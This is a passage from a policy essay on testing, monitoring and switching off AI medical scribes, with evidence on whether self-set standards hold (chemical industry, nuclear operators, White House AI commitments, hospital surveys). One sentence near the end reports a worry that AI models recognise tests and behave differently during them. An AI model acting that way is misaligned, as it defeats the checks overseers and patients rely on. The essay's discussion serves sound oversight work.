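Three errors in 500 notes would therefore fail. The error rate in the sample is only 0.6%, but the upper bound is about 1.5%. A scribe with a true error rate of 1% makes five errors in 500 notes on average, but by chance it makes three or fewer about 26% of the time. In 775 notes, the same scribe averages nearly eight errors and makes three or fewer only about 5% of the time. The UC Davis scribe would have failed by a wide margin, because 19 of its 356 drafts were seriously flawed, which gives an upper bound of nearly 8%.

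A short test is also hard on good scribes, because a single unlucky draft fails them.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of passing with no errors in 300 notes | Chance of passing with up to three errors in 775 notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 46% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 99% |

A scribe with half the permitted error rate would fail the short test nearly four times out of five. The clinic should pay for the longer test if it expects the scribe to be good but not superb.

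It also has to choose the sample size before it starts. Suppose it checks 300 notes, finds an error, and extends the test to 475 notes, then to 630 and 775 if the scribe keeps failing. A scribe with a true error rate of 1% then has four chances to pass, and will do so about 11% of the time instead of 5%. The calculations also assume that one error doesn't make another more likely. If a faulty microphone in one room causes most of the errors, 300 notes from that room are weak evidence of the error rate in the rest of the clinic.

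The number of notes needed is almost the same whatever the size of the clinic. A practice with two doctors needs 300 notes, the same number as a large hospital, which is a much heavier burden for the practice. Several small practices could pool their results if they use the same version of the scribe with the same settings.

### Testing on local patients

A vendor's test results may not apply to the clinic, because the scribe's performance depends on how and where people use it. None of the three products that Fox and colleagues audited had access to a patient record, and many of the notes contained invented names, sexes or dates. Excluding these errors, the share of notes with a failure falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. A clinic that connects its scribe to its records might avoid some of these errors. One product repeatedly left out the doctor's diagnosis in both note formats tested, so the clinic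 should test the format it intends to use.

Scripted consultations are a poor substitute for real ones. In the same audit, 18.3% of notes from scenarios the researchers wrote to make the scribes fail contained a failure, compared with 43.4% of notes from recorded British consultations with actors as patients. Real visits may be messier than the ones with actors.

The overall error rate can also meet the limit when the rate for one group of patients is far above it. Suppose one patient in ten has a speech impairment or an accent the scribe handles badly, and 5% of their drafts contain a serious error, compared with 0.3% for everyone else. The overall rate is 0.77%, which is within the limit, but the risk to this group is about 17 times that of other patients. A random sample of 775 notes would include only about 78 from the group. Even if none of those 78 had a serious error, the upper bound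 on the group's error rate would be 3.8%.

The clinic needs about 300 clean notes from these patients alone to show that the scribe meets the 1% limit for this group. At 200 visits a month, collecting them would take six weeks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether a system should have to pass in every relevant group. For errors that can injure people, it should at least have to pass in any group where there is a known reason to expect trouble. If the clinic can't collect enough notes from such a group, it can exclude those patients from the scribe's permitted use until it has better evidence.

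The official advice on this point may change because the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. The 2023 version, in which NIST asks organisations to evaluate fairness and bias, is still online during the revision. The clinic has a safety reason to test groups separately whatever NIST decides.

### Reviewers who disagree and AI graders that miss omissions

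With a limit of 1%, a sample of 300 notes passes if it has no serious errors and fails if it has one, so a single disputed note can decide the result. Reviewers often disagree. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which raters scored 220 emergency department notes twice on a widely used quality scale, and there was almost no correlation (0.07) between their scores. The clinic should have two people review each note independently and agree in advance how to resolve disagreements. It could ask a third reviewer to decide or, more cautiously, count every disputed error.

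Reviewers also miss errors. If they find only 70% of the serious ones, a scribe with a true rate of 1% will appear to have a rate of 0.7%, and the clinic will need about 430 clean notes instead of 300.

Doctors review notes of their own visits quickly but may forget what the patient said. At UC Davis, they took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the questionnaire. The clinic in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also relied on clinicians to audit a random selection of their own notes. An independent reviewer with a recording might need 15 minutes per note, or about 194 hours for 775 notes, and twice that with two reviewers.

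An AI model could do this work far more cheaply, but it tends to miss omissions, the most common kind of error. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error, and asked AI graders to score both notes in each pair. A grader that guessed would score the flawed note lower half the time. Eight grader designs scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained added or altered information, but in only 50% to 63% when it left out a fact. In three published audits that they cite, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all scribe errors.

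The graders improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. If 1% of drafts had a serious omission, a clinic relying on this grader would catch fewer than four of the ten in every 1,000 drafts and might conclude that the scribe had passed. People don't seem to share this weakness. In another study cited in the same paper, physicians caught omissions about as often as other planted errors.

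The choice of grader also changes the result. In the audit, two AI models separately reviewed a sample of notes under the same strict instruction. One confirmed failures in 54.8% of the notes and the other in 27.8%. The clinic can use an AI grader to search for invented facts, but people should check for omissions and make the final count. Whenever the grader's model or instructions change, the clinic should retest it on notes with known errors.

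### Errors too rare for a sample

Some errors are so dangerous that even one in 10,000 drafts would be too many. To show that the rate is below that, the clinic would need to review about 30,000 drafts and find no such error. At 15 minutes per draft, this would take one reviewer 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work, and the vendor would have changed the scribe long before the review ended.

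The clinic therefore has to prevent these errors or look for them directly. One scribe audited by Fox and colleagues recorded a definite aspirin allergy when a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer. A note like that could lead staff to withhold a standard treatment for a suspected heart attack. The clinic can reduce the danger by blocking the scribe from writing to the allergy list or the prescribing system, so a doctor has to enter that information by hand. It can also stage consultations with likely traps, such as an inaudible answer or a treatment that the doctor proposes and then retracts. If the scribe fails one of these tests, the clinic learns what to fix, but a hundred passes won't show that the error rate is below one in 10,000.

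NIST asks organisations to document the risks they can't measure. The clinic could do this with a short list of dangerous errors and the safeguard against each, so that nobody mistakes passing the 1% limit for evidence about these errors.

### Monitoring and stopping

A scribe that passes testing can get worse later. Tests before launch mostly take place in controlled conditions that can't reproduce real use, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers. People at the workshops also described a lack of standards for monitoring and of guidance on how to respond when monitoring reveals a problem.

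The clinic can write its own plan for both before launch. Each month, reviewers check 100 randomly chosen notes, and the clinic stops using the scribe if they find three or more with serious errors. It also stops if reviewers have found seven or more among the 600 notes checked over the last six months.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of three or more in one month | Chance of seven or more in six months |
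|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Under 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 8% | 39% |
| 2% | 32% | 96% |
| 5% | 88% | Almost 100% |

The monthly rule usually catches a sudden collapse within weeks and rarely stops a good scribe by mistake. The six-month rule catches a scribe that has drifted to twice the limit. Neither rule is good at detecting a rate just above 1%, so the clinic may slightly exceed its limit for a long time without knowing. It could shorten that time by sampling more notes, which would take one reviewer about 25 hours per 100 notes.

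Taylor and colleagues recommend also tracking how much doctors edit the drafts, which vendors can measure automatically. The figure is hard to interpret because fewer changes can mean better drafts or less careful reading. At UC Davis, doctors changed a median of 8.3% of the words in family practice notes and 34.4% in ear, nose and throat notes, so the clinic should compare each specialty with its own past figures and take an extra sample when there is an unexpected change.

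A vendor's update is a bigger problem, because the clinic tested the old version. Even an update with the same average accuracy can be worse for some patients. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) shows that models which sort people into categories can have similar overall accuracy but be wrong about different people. Similarly, a new version of a scribe might stop confusing drug names but start leaving out allergies, with the same total number of serious errors.

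The clinic's contract should therefore require a version number, notice of each update and the right to keep or return to the previous version. The ICO recommends saving earlier models for this purpose, but a deployer needs the vendor's help to do so. The clinic can also keep about 300 recordings, with patients' permission, list the important facts in each, and run them through every new version. If reviewers check only those facts, at five minutes a note, each round takes about 25 hours. Weekly updates would make even this impractical, so the clinic could ask for quarterly updates, with exceptions for urgent repairs.

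If the vendor changes the scribe without telling the clinic, the only sign may be that the drafts look different. The clinic can check for changes by playing the same small set of recordings to the scribe every week. Because a scribe can produce different notes from the same recording even without an update, one odd draft is weak evidence of a change. If the same new mistake appears in ten recordings, the clinic has good reason to call the vendor.

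After a stop, the clinic should restart the scribe only when the repaired version passes the original test at the original threshold. A vendor's report that it has fixed the problem isn't enough.

### Who can switch the scribe off

NIST acknowledges that using its framework won't by itself create accountability or the right incentives. The clinic has to assign specific people to enforce the standard and give them time to do it.

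One named person, perhaps a senior doctor, should be responsible for the standard. That person keeps the test results, arranges the monthly samples, receives notice of updates and reports to the clinic's managers. If a committee shares the job, each member can assume that somebody else has read the latest sample.

Somebody outside the project should have the power to stop it. The people who chose the scribe may have promised savings or praised it to colleagues, which makes a bad result harder for them to accept. NIST asks for regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who weren't the system's front-line developers. It also asks organisations to make executives responsible for decisions about AI risk and to decide who can deactivate a system, but it doesn't say that this person should be independent of the project. The clinic could give the power to its head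 of patient safety, who would stop the scribe first and hear the project team's objections afterwards.

This power is of little use if the clinic can't work without the scribe, so the clinic should keep a plan for working with shorter patient lists and dictation, and test that plan for one day each year.

Error reports can catch some errors that the monthly sample misses. A rare and dangerous error will probably never appear in a sample of 100 notes, but a doctor, pharmacist or patient may notice it in the other 1,900. The ICO tells organisations to log every complaint about an AI system, with the response and its date, and to look for patterns. Reports can't show the error rate, because nobody knows how many errors went unreported, and a month without reports may only mean that staff are busy. Even with repeated reminders, most of the UC Davis volunteers assessed fewer than the 20 notes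 they had agreed to. A deployer should therefore investigate after a single report of a serious error, and continue the monthly sample however few reports it receives.

Sooner or later, somebody will have a good reason to ask for an exception to the rules. A doctor with a broken wrist might ask to use the scribe for telephone consultations, which the clinic doesn't allow. The head of patient safety could agree for four weeks if a colleague checks every note for invented examinations. The clinic should record who asked, who agreed, why, which visits the exception covers and when it ends. If the doctor needs more time, somebody has to make and sign a new decision. The owner should also count the exceptions every quarter, because ten for telephone consultations would mean that the clinic has started using the scribe for a purpose it never tested.

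## Whether standards that organisations set for themselves hold

A clinic that follows the steps in the previous section has a limit of one serious error in 100 drafts, a monthly check of a sample of drafts, and somebody who can switch the AI scribe off. Keeping to the limit is easy while the scribe meets it, but when the scribe fails, the clinic has to see fewer patients or pay for another way of writing notes. Usually no law stops the clinic from raising the limit to two in 100 instead.

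An organisation can also set its standard too low and then keep to it. Researchers have little direct evidence about either problem for AI tools. Much of the best evidence comes from chemical plants and nuclear power stations, whose owners made similar promises decades ago.

### What an organisation can do better than a regulator

An organisation that uses an AI product can test it on the people it will affect. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were using the program, which was developed by Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems. In about 38,000 stays at the university's hospital, the program missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays. Epic had reported much better results.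 In 2022, Epic overhauled the program and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

Organisations can also act quickly. A clinic that discovers its scribe incorrectly transcribes the names of two heart drugs can stop using it for cardiology visits the next day. The EU took eight months to postpone a deadline, even though most of its lawmakers agreed. The clinic can also set a stricter limit for chemotherapy than for travel vaccinations, whereas a regulator could not realistically set a separate limit for every kind of visit.

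Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary rules also let companies try different methods and use the same method in several countries. If ten hospitals test their AI scribes in ten ways, they may discover which test finds the most errors before a regulator requires a worse one.

Organisations also have reputations to protect. A law firm that files a brief with invented cases may be named in the newspapers, which gives its partners a reason besides fines to check citations. This concern for reputation works best when outsiders can see the error and know who made it.

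### Who pays for the error

In the earlier example of a bank that uses AI to copy account numbers from letters, a $2 check prevents $5 of expected loss per letter, so the bank is careless under the Hand formula if it skips the check. But if most customers never notice the mistake or never claim, the bank might bear only a fifth of that loss. The check would then cost the bank $2 and save it $1. A bank that looks only at its own accounts would skip the check and come out $1 ahead on each letter, while its customers lose $4.

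The bank would have to bear at least 40% of the loss before the check paid for itself. The check prevents one misdirected payment in every 1,000 letters, so it would also break even if each misdirected payment cost the bank a further $1,000 in business lost through damage to its reputation. But customers who never notice the mistake won't take their business elsewhere.

Competition makes it harder for a careful bank to do better. If it handles a million letters a year, the check costs $2 million that a careless rival doesn't spend. The careful bank could advertise its lower error rate, but the rival can count errors more leniently and publish a rate that looks just as good. Because customers can't compare the two banks, they have no reason to pay more for the careful service, which makes the bank less likely to keep providing it.

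An organisation that judges its own results has many chances to be lenient. Suppose the clinic's monthly sample contains three serious errors, just enough to require it to stop using the scribe. If the waiting list is long, someone can keep the scribe in use by arguing, perhaps sincerely, that one of the errors was cosmetic. Giving the decision to the head of patient safety helps, but doesn't make it independent, because that person still works for the clinic.

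The clinic's right to set this limit is also open to question. Its managers chose how many patients may end up with a serious error in their records, and those patients had no vote. The clinic could make the choice fairer by inviting patients to help set the limit, but a patient who disagreed would still have no right to a stricter one.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, worked out when the prospect of paying damages leads companies to take enough care. In the model, a company spends an amount *x* on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *h*. The best choice for society is the one that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

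*x* + *p(x)* × *h*

A company that worries only about lawsuits minimises something else:

*x* + *p(x)* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *q* is the chance that the victim sues, and *y* is the value of everything the company owns. The last term is the smaller of *h* and *y*, because a company can't pay out more than it has. If victims always sue and the company can always pay, the two expressions are the same, and liability alone produces the right amount of care. The bank that bears a fifth of the loss has a *q* of 0.2, so it spends too little on care.

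Regulation has a different weakness in the model. The regulator knows how risks vary across the industry but not how risky each company is, so it sets one standard for all companies, based on the average risk. Companies with below-average risks have to spend too much, and the most dangerous ones can spend too little.

An example with three banks shows how the two methods can work together. The banks differ only in how much a misdirected payment costs the customer. Each check costs $2 a letter and catches half of the remaining errors. Each bank bears a fifth of the loss.

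| Customer's loss from a misdirected payment | Checks worth their cost | Checks the bank makes under liability alone | Checks under liability and a one-check rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $5,000 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $25,000 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The one-check rule wastes $1 a letter at the first bank, where the check costs $2 and prevents $1 of loss, but gains $3 a letter at the second. The third bank already does more than the rule requires because its possible losses are so large. Shavell found that combining regulation with liability is usually best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier companies to exceed it. If lawsuits are very unlikely or companies have very little money, liability adds nothing and safety depends on regulation alone.

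Shavell's model does not include self-set standards, but the third column is a good guess at the standards a purely self-interested bank would set for itself. The model therefore suggests that such standards should be good enough for, for example, a manufacturer that uses AI to forecast how many screws it needs. The manufacturer will suffer from nearly every mistake itself, so the public has little reason to care what error rate it accepts. An AI scribe is close to the opposite case, because patients rarely learn of an error, and Shavell names health risks as a kind of harm that victims may be unable to trace to its source.

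The companion article, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), added the cost of running each system to the comparison. Its overall conclusion was that the law should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. But this doesn't mean that a regulator would choose a sensible limit for scribes, because the model assumes that the regulator at least knows how the risks are distributed, and nobody knows that yet for scribes.

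The model also assumes that companies care only about money. Many doctors would check a note carefully even if nobody could sue them, and hospital managers may also want to protect patients. Only organisations' track records can show how far such motives make up for weak financial incentives.

### The chemical industry's promise

American chemical companies had strong reasons to want a better reputation in the 1980s. A leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so accidents at careless companies also hurt careful ones.

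In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Members agreed to follow six codes with more than 100 management practices, including practices for pollution, process safety and emergency planning. The codes set no limit on emissions. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association an annual report signed by its chief executive. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices.

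King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members became cleaner. They had some reason to expect improvement, because executives might be ashamed to lag behind their peers, managers might come to see pollution as their responsibility, and companies might learn cheaper ways to reduce it at the association's many meetings. However, a board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for breaking the codes.

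The researchers used the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level they would expect for a plant of its size and type in that year.

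Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and then improved more slowly than non-members. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that allows for lasting differences between companies, the difference in the rate of improvement was no longer statistically significant. They therefore had good evidence that membership didn't speed up improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed improvement.

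Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in the same period. A member could have published an accurate graph of its falling emissions and credited Responsible Care, and few readers would have known that companies outside the programme were doing at least as well. A hospital that reports fewer errors by its AI scribe after adopting an AI policy could mislead people in the same way, because the vendor may have improved the product for all its customers.

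The study measured only toxic emissions, not everything the codes covered. Its models explained only a small part of the variation between companies, and members may have looked dirtier at the start partly because they reported their emissions more honestly. But in a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used different methods and found a worse result. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the kinds of company that chose to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution at all plants in their sample was falling by about 4% a year, so members were roughly four years behind where they might have been.

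A voluntary programme can attract companies that care more about the reputation it gives them than about meeting its standards, and these companies can do the minimum after joining. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. This gives each company a reason to leave the hard work to the others.

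### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution didn't

The programme seems to have done better on accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents that killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented about three such accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a fall of 69%.

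That estimate is much less certain than it sounds. It is significant only at the 10% level, a looser test than researchers normally use, and the effect on fatal accidents alone was not significant. Member plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year for every 100 plants compared with 1.12. The estimated benefit comes from a statistical model that corrects for members being more dangerous to begin with. In that model, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other plants. This is possible, since members tended to be larger and dirtier, but the 69% estimate depends on it.

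Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation for the difference is more persuasive than the exact figure. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and raises its insurance premiums, and managers can often make one less likely by paying closer attention to safety. Workers also have reason to cooperate because they want to avoid being hurt. Cutting pollution, by contrast, usually means buying new equipment, and most of the benefit goes to people outside the plant. In terms of the bank example, the company bears most of the loss from an explosion but much less than a fifth of the loss from a toxic but legal emission.

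The same pattern may appear in an organisation's standards for AI. A hospital might use AI to write notes and send bills. When the billing tool undercharges an insurer, the hospital loses money, so it will probably notice the error and fix it quickly. But if the note-writing tool leaves out a symptom, the patient bears most of the harm, and the hospital may never find out.

In 2002 the association announced independent audits of its members, and it made them compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared member plants with others from 1995 to 2010. Their preliminary results showed no significant fall in members' emissions relative to other plants after the audits began. The auditors had to confirm that a company had a system for managing its environmental goals, which left the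 company free to choose modest ones.

Responsible Care may have influenced legislation, an effect that comparisons between plants would miss. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that government rules covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Legislators may have learned from the voluntary codes what was practical, or they may have acted for other reasons. Either way, the law came to require companies outside the programme, including careless ones, to do much of what its members had promised.

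### When companies keep such promises

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines whether industrial plants complied better with the law after promising to police themselves. It covers American plants subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces fines for companies that find, report and correct their own violations, and a plant that uses this policy is in effect promising to police itself.

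Plants were more likely to keep the promise if inspectors closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made it in response to an explicit threat from the regulator. This may mean that threats lead plants to commit on paper without changing what they do, while regular inspection supports people who already want to comply. It could also mean that regulators mostly threaten badly run plants, which would have struggled anyway.

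Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through on their commitments to regulate themselves, so self-regulation did least for the plants that most needed to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can usefully add to enforcement but can't replace it.

The finding on inspection is discouraging for AI scribes, because in most places no inspector compares a hospital's notes with recordings. A hospital with strong safety habits may keep to its limit anyway, but one that already ignores its hand-washing rules is unlikely to follow its rules on software. A policy that relies on self-set standards would treat both hospitals alike.

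### How the nuclear operators did it

The best-known success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the American companies that operated nuclear plants founded INPO to set standards and inspect one another, and every operator joined.

About every two years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team that includes experienced staff from other companies to each US nuclear plant for a week or two. The team watches operators work, interviews staff and gives the plant a grade. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it has shown them to the chief executives of all the companies at their annual meeting, so an executive responsible for a badly run plant has had to sit among peers who know its grade. The industry's insurer also uses the grades when it sets premiums.

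Safety improved. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2000 it had fewer than one. Nobody can say how much of this improvement was due to INPO. Every operator belonged, so researchers had no non-members to compare them with, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after the accident.

The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, nuclear executives believed that one more serious accident anywhere could close the whole industry. A company in Ohio therefore had a selfish reason to care how a company in Pennsylvania trained its operators. Chemical companies shared a reputation too, but a chemical plant's ordinary emissions were unlikely to shut down its competitors.

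The operators could also speak frankly and help one another avoid mistakes without losing customers, because most of them sold electricity in separate territories at prices set by state regulators. King and Lenox point out that there were few companies and that regulation had reduced competition between them. Thousands of hospitals and clinics would find it much harder to watch one another.

INPO could not always get plants to change through shame and advice alone. It criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without success. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a severe report for the company's board, and the two top executives left within about a year of the shutdown. King and Lenox use Rees's phrase "regulatory gorilla in the closet" to describe the NRC's role. They report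 that INPO has twice disclosed its own assessment to the NRC, and that one of these disclosures led to a shutdown order.

Even this arrangement could miss a serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor. Only a thin inner lining was holding back the pressure. Both INPO's teams and the NRC's inspectors had visited the plant during the years it was leaking.

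In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King later named some features common to programmes that work. Campaign groups or the threat of regulation put pressure on members, somebody impartial checks whether they comply, and members can revise the rules. A general fear of regulation, which nuclear operators lived with every day, differs from an agency's demand to one particular plant, so King's list does not necessarily contradict Short and Toffel's finding about threats.

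A group of hospitals could copy some of this. Reviewers from one hospital could check a sample of another's AI notes each year, and the chief executives could see every hospital's results. An insurer could charge less to hospitals that passed. But a dangerous AI scribe in one hospital doesn't put the others at risk of closure. The scheme would also lack an agency that could order a hospital to withdraw a scribe if disapproval from peers wasn't enough.

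### What AI developers promised the White House

Developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, have also made voluntary promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included having people attack the models before release to find dangerous behaviour, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model.

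Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies on these eight commitments, which they divided into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. For each question, they searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave the company a point if they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six companies each scored at least 60%, and all were members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety work. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

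These figures measure what the companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security could score zero if it kept its defences secret to avoid helping thieves. Some of the companies develop few models, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applied to them, and Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. A high score can also overstate the effect of a promise, because the researchers couldn't tell whether the company would have done the same things without it.

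The results are more useful as criticism of how the White House and the companies wrote the promises. One commitment is to "empower" trust and safety teams, but no outsider could say when a team has enough power. Only one of the eight required public reporting, and nobody was assigned to monitor whether the companies kept the rest. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it, and that they fit the company's business. The scores predate the 2026 White House accord, so they can't show whether companies are keeping newer promises.

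Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared voluntary frontier commitments with five other arrangements for governing AI, including the FDA's review of medical devices. Rost rated the FDA strong on accountability, partly because it publishes summaries of its decisions and can order recalls. Rost rated the voluntary commitments' institutional design the weakest of the six, although these commitments are the rules that actually govern the most capable systems. The ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost acknowledges that the weakness may have little to do with how capable the models are, since the companies designed the commitments to be voluntary.

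The 53% is not an estimate of how often hospitals or banks keep their own standards, because the developers promised to guard against rare and severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. It may take years to learn whether those precautions were good enough, whereas a clinic can learn within weeks whether its scribe makes serious errors in more than 1% of notes. Rost also worries about models that recognise a test and behave differently during it, a problem that disclosure alone can't solve. A clinic can reduce this risk by checking notes from ordinary visits against recordings, since nothing marks those visits as a test.

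The incentives also differ. A developer that delays a model for safety reasons may fall behind rivals across the world, whereas a clinic that suspends its AI scribe mostly loses time. But journalists, researchers and governments watch a famous developer, while hardly anybody outside a local clinic will ask whether it took its March sample. The lesson about wording carries over most easily from developers to clinics. A hospital's promise of "responsible use of AI", like a company's promise to empower a team, is too vague for anyone to show that it has been broken.

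### Whether hospitals test their AI

Surveys of American hospitals come closer to showing what deployers do when the choice is largely theirs. One of the first national analyses, published by Paige Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, used a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. Of the 2,425 hospitals they analysed, 65% used AI or other predictive models, for instance to estimate which patients were likely to deteriorate or return after discharge.

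Among the hospitals that used such models, 61% said they had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% said they had tested them for bias. Nearly four in ten did not report testing for accuracy locally, which is the most basic check and the kind that exposed the faults in the sepsis program at Michigan. Most hospitals got their models from the company that supplied their record system, so many of those that skipped the check were probably relying on the seller's claims about accuracy.

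The federal office for health information technology later analysed the 2024 round of the survey and reported higher figures. About 82% of hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated it for accuracy, 74% said they did so for bias, and 79% said they monitored it after introducing it. The two analyses may have counted partial testing differently, so the real increase could be smaller than it looks.

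The increase may not be entirely voluntary either. A federal rule issued in May 2024 required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts, from May 2025, to identify and reduce discrimination by tools that support decisions about patients. Some hospitals may have started testing for bias because they knew the rule was coming. That would fit Short and Toffel's finding that organisations police themselves better when a regulator is paying attention.

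These surveys rely on hospitals' own reports, and "evaluated" can mean very little. A hospital could answer yes whether it had compared thousands of predictions with patient outcomes or only looked briefly at a vendor's chart. The published figures also don't show how many hospitals set an acceptance threshold before testing, or how many stopped using a model that failed to meet it. Most of the models predict events that later either happen or don't, which makes them easier to check than an AI scribe.

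Nong and colleagues also found that hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had developed models themselves. Testing takes analysts and data that a small independent hospital may not have. Even if every hospital were equally conscientious, leaving each one to set and enforce its own standard would therefore protect patients unequally. A rural hospital may buy the same model as a large university hospital, but the model may never have been tested on the rural hospital's patients.

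## Outside checks on standards that companies write themselves

A rural hospital that can't afford to test an AI model on its own patients could pay an outside tester to do it. An outside tester might also help a richer hospital that is tempted to excuse a bad result. The hospital still writes the standard in both cases, so the value of the check depends on whether the tester can refuse approval and what the hospital loses if the tester does refuse.

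| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can refuse | What follows a failure | Does it reach deployers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced self-regulation: the state approves the firm's own rules | The firm pays its inspectors, the state pays for approval and audits | The regulator | Legal penalties | It could |
| Regulatory market: the firm buys oversight from a licensed private regulator | The firm | Government, which licenses the private regulators | Penalties for the firm, and loss of licence for a lax regulator | It could |
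| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The firm | The certifier | Correction, or loss of the certificate | Yes |
| Insurance | The firm | The insurer | The insurer pays covered claims, and may raise its price or end cover | Yes |
| Purchase contract | The buyer, through the price | The buyer | Whatever the contract provides | Yes |
| White House accord of September 2026 | The developer | Nobody outside the company | No stated penalty | No |
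| Standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Probably the industry | Undecided | Undecided | No |

### Rules that the state approves

Ian Ayres, an American legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, described enforced self-regulation in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under this model, the state would order the clinic with the AI scribe to write its own rules. The clinic might propose a limit of one serious error in 100 drafts, a monthly check of a sample of drafts and a procedure for switching the scribe off. The regulator would invite patient groups to comment, then approve the rules or send them back as too lenient. The clinic would pay its own inspectors to enforce the approved rules. If managers overruled the inspectors, the chief inspector would have to tell the regulator. Government inspectors would mainly check that the clinic's inspectors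 were independent and competent. The state could punish the clinic for breaking its own rules.

The clinic would need the regulator's approval to raise its limit to two in 100, so it could no longer do that on its own because the waiting list was long. A public body would also have a say in how many patients may have a serious error in their records. The FDA already does something similar when it clears a manufacturer's plan for future updates, in which the manufacturer proposes the tests that each update must pass.

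Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to start with persuasion, then move up through warnings and fines to the loss of a licence. They argued that a regulator with severe penalties available would rarely have to use them. The federal regulator, which could shut a plant, gave the nuclear operators' institute that kind of support.

The model's main weakness is how much work it creates for the regulator. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals. If each used ten AI tools and an official needed one day to review the standard for each tool, the reviews would occupy about 270 officials for a year, and vendors would change many of the tools in that time. A regulator could reduce the work by publishing a default standard and reviewing only the hospitals that wanted a different one. Officials who negotiate with the same companies for years may also come to see problems as the companies do, which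 is known as regulatory capture.

### Oversight that firms must buy

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that government choose the goals of AI regulation and that licensed private regulators compete to find the best way of reaching them. They see two problems with current AI regulation. Governments struggle to turn legal goals into technical requirements, and when they leave that job to industry, private actors end up making value judgements that belong to accountable public bodies.

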